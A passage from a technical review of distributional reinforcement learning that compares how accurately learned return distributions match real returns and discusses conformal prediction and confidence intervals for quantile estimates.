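Another explanation is that the learned spread combines chance in the game with uncertainty about the network's parameters. Clements, Robaglia and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to separate the two, using the learned return distribution to estimate chance and a Bayesian method to estimate parameter uncertainty. Prasad's results only partly fit this explanation. Networks trained on the same game from different random starts reproduced a median of 3.8% of one another's largest gaps, as we would expect if the gaps did not come from the game. But more experience should reduce parameter uncertainty and so shrink the gaps,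 whereas the largest gaps in Breakout grew from 0.135 after 500,000 steps to 0.181 after 3 million, while the score rose from 8.6 to 14.4.

Learned return distributions can also be too wide outside small games. In *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Haußmann and Kandemir (2026) trained simulated robots, froze their policies and compared the critics' predicted return distributions with real returns. They removed any error in the mean and divided the remaining distance by the standard deviation of the real returns. On this scale, a critic that predicted no randomness would have an error of 1.

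| Robot | IQN | Haußmann and Kandemir's critic |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1.05 | 0.43 |
| Walker2d | 3.99 | 0.92 |
| Hopper | 10.36 | 2.25 |
| Ant | 0.73 | 0.59 |

IQN was less accurate than a prediction that returns don't vary at all on three of the four robots. An error above 2 is possible only if the predicted spread is larger than the real one, and in Hopper IQN's predicted spread must have been at least nine times as large. Haußmann and Kandemir's critic learns a model from which the agent can draw any number of sample returns. It was more accurate than IQN on every robot, but its error in Hopper was still above 2.

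If changing policies are a major cause, critics should do better when the policy stays fixed. In *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Groom, Darvariu and colleagues (2026) trained several critics on one frozen policy for a robot task. C51 came closest to the real returns, IQN was somewhat farther away, and Value Flows was more than three times as far away as IQN. In a simpler task, the critics learned from samples of the real return instead of their own estimates, and the right action depended on the 90% quantile. C51 and IQN chose correctly every time. These results fit Prasad's explanation, but Groom and colleagues did not compare fixed and changing policies or measure excess gaps.

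### Prediction intervals with a coverage guarantee

*Conformal prediction* corrects a model's predictions without requiring knowledge of why they are wrong. It measures how far real outcomes fall from the predictions on held-out data and uses those errors to set a margin. For 90% coverage, the margin is wide enough to include about 90% of the held-out outcomes. The standard guarantee requires new cases to resemble the held-out data.

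Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, adapted this to returns that never fully arrive because the task has no end. They add up the rewards from the next k steps and complete the return with a random draw from the learned distribution at the state reached:

estimated return = R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹Rₖ + γᵏZ̃

Here Z̃ is the random draw. With a larger k, the intervals depend less on the learned distribution, but they are wider and require longer records. Because neighbouring steps in a run are related, Gan and colleagues pick steps at random from the stored data, favouring those that resemble the states where they want predictions. In two simulated environments, intervals taken directly from learned quantiles contained the real return less than 90% of the time, while the corrected intervals did so close to 90% of the time.

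These intervals would not solve the problem that Prasad found. They guarantee coverage only on average over all states, so they could miss in every one of the top 2% and still achieve 90% coverage overall. Gan and colleagues also use the same margin above and below the estimated mean. Gambles A and B each pay an amount 1.5 from their mean a quarter of the time, so at 90% coverage both would get the interval from 0 to 3, although A never pays less than 1. The method also works with other error measures, including ones based on quantiles, which could give uneven margins.

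*Echoes of Socratic Doubt* (Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues, 2024) builds calibration into a quantile-based agent. Prasad names this method and Gan and colleagues' method as calibrated alternatives that the audit did not test.

Confidence intervals for the learned quantiles cover the values on which quantile learning settles, which may differ from the real quantiles. *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the sampling error of learned quantiles is still poorly understood, and develops a theory of it. Cheng (2026), in *Online Inference for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, gives intervals that an agent can update as it learns. The width of one kind shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. For the robot whose 40 quantile estimates all missed the risk of a crash, an interval around the lowest estimate could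 become very narrow without ever including the real quantile.
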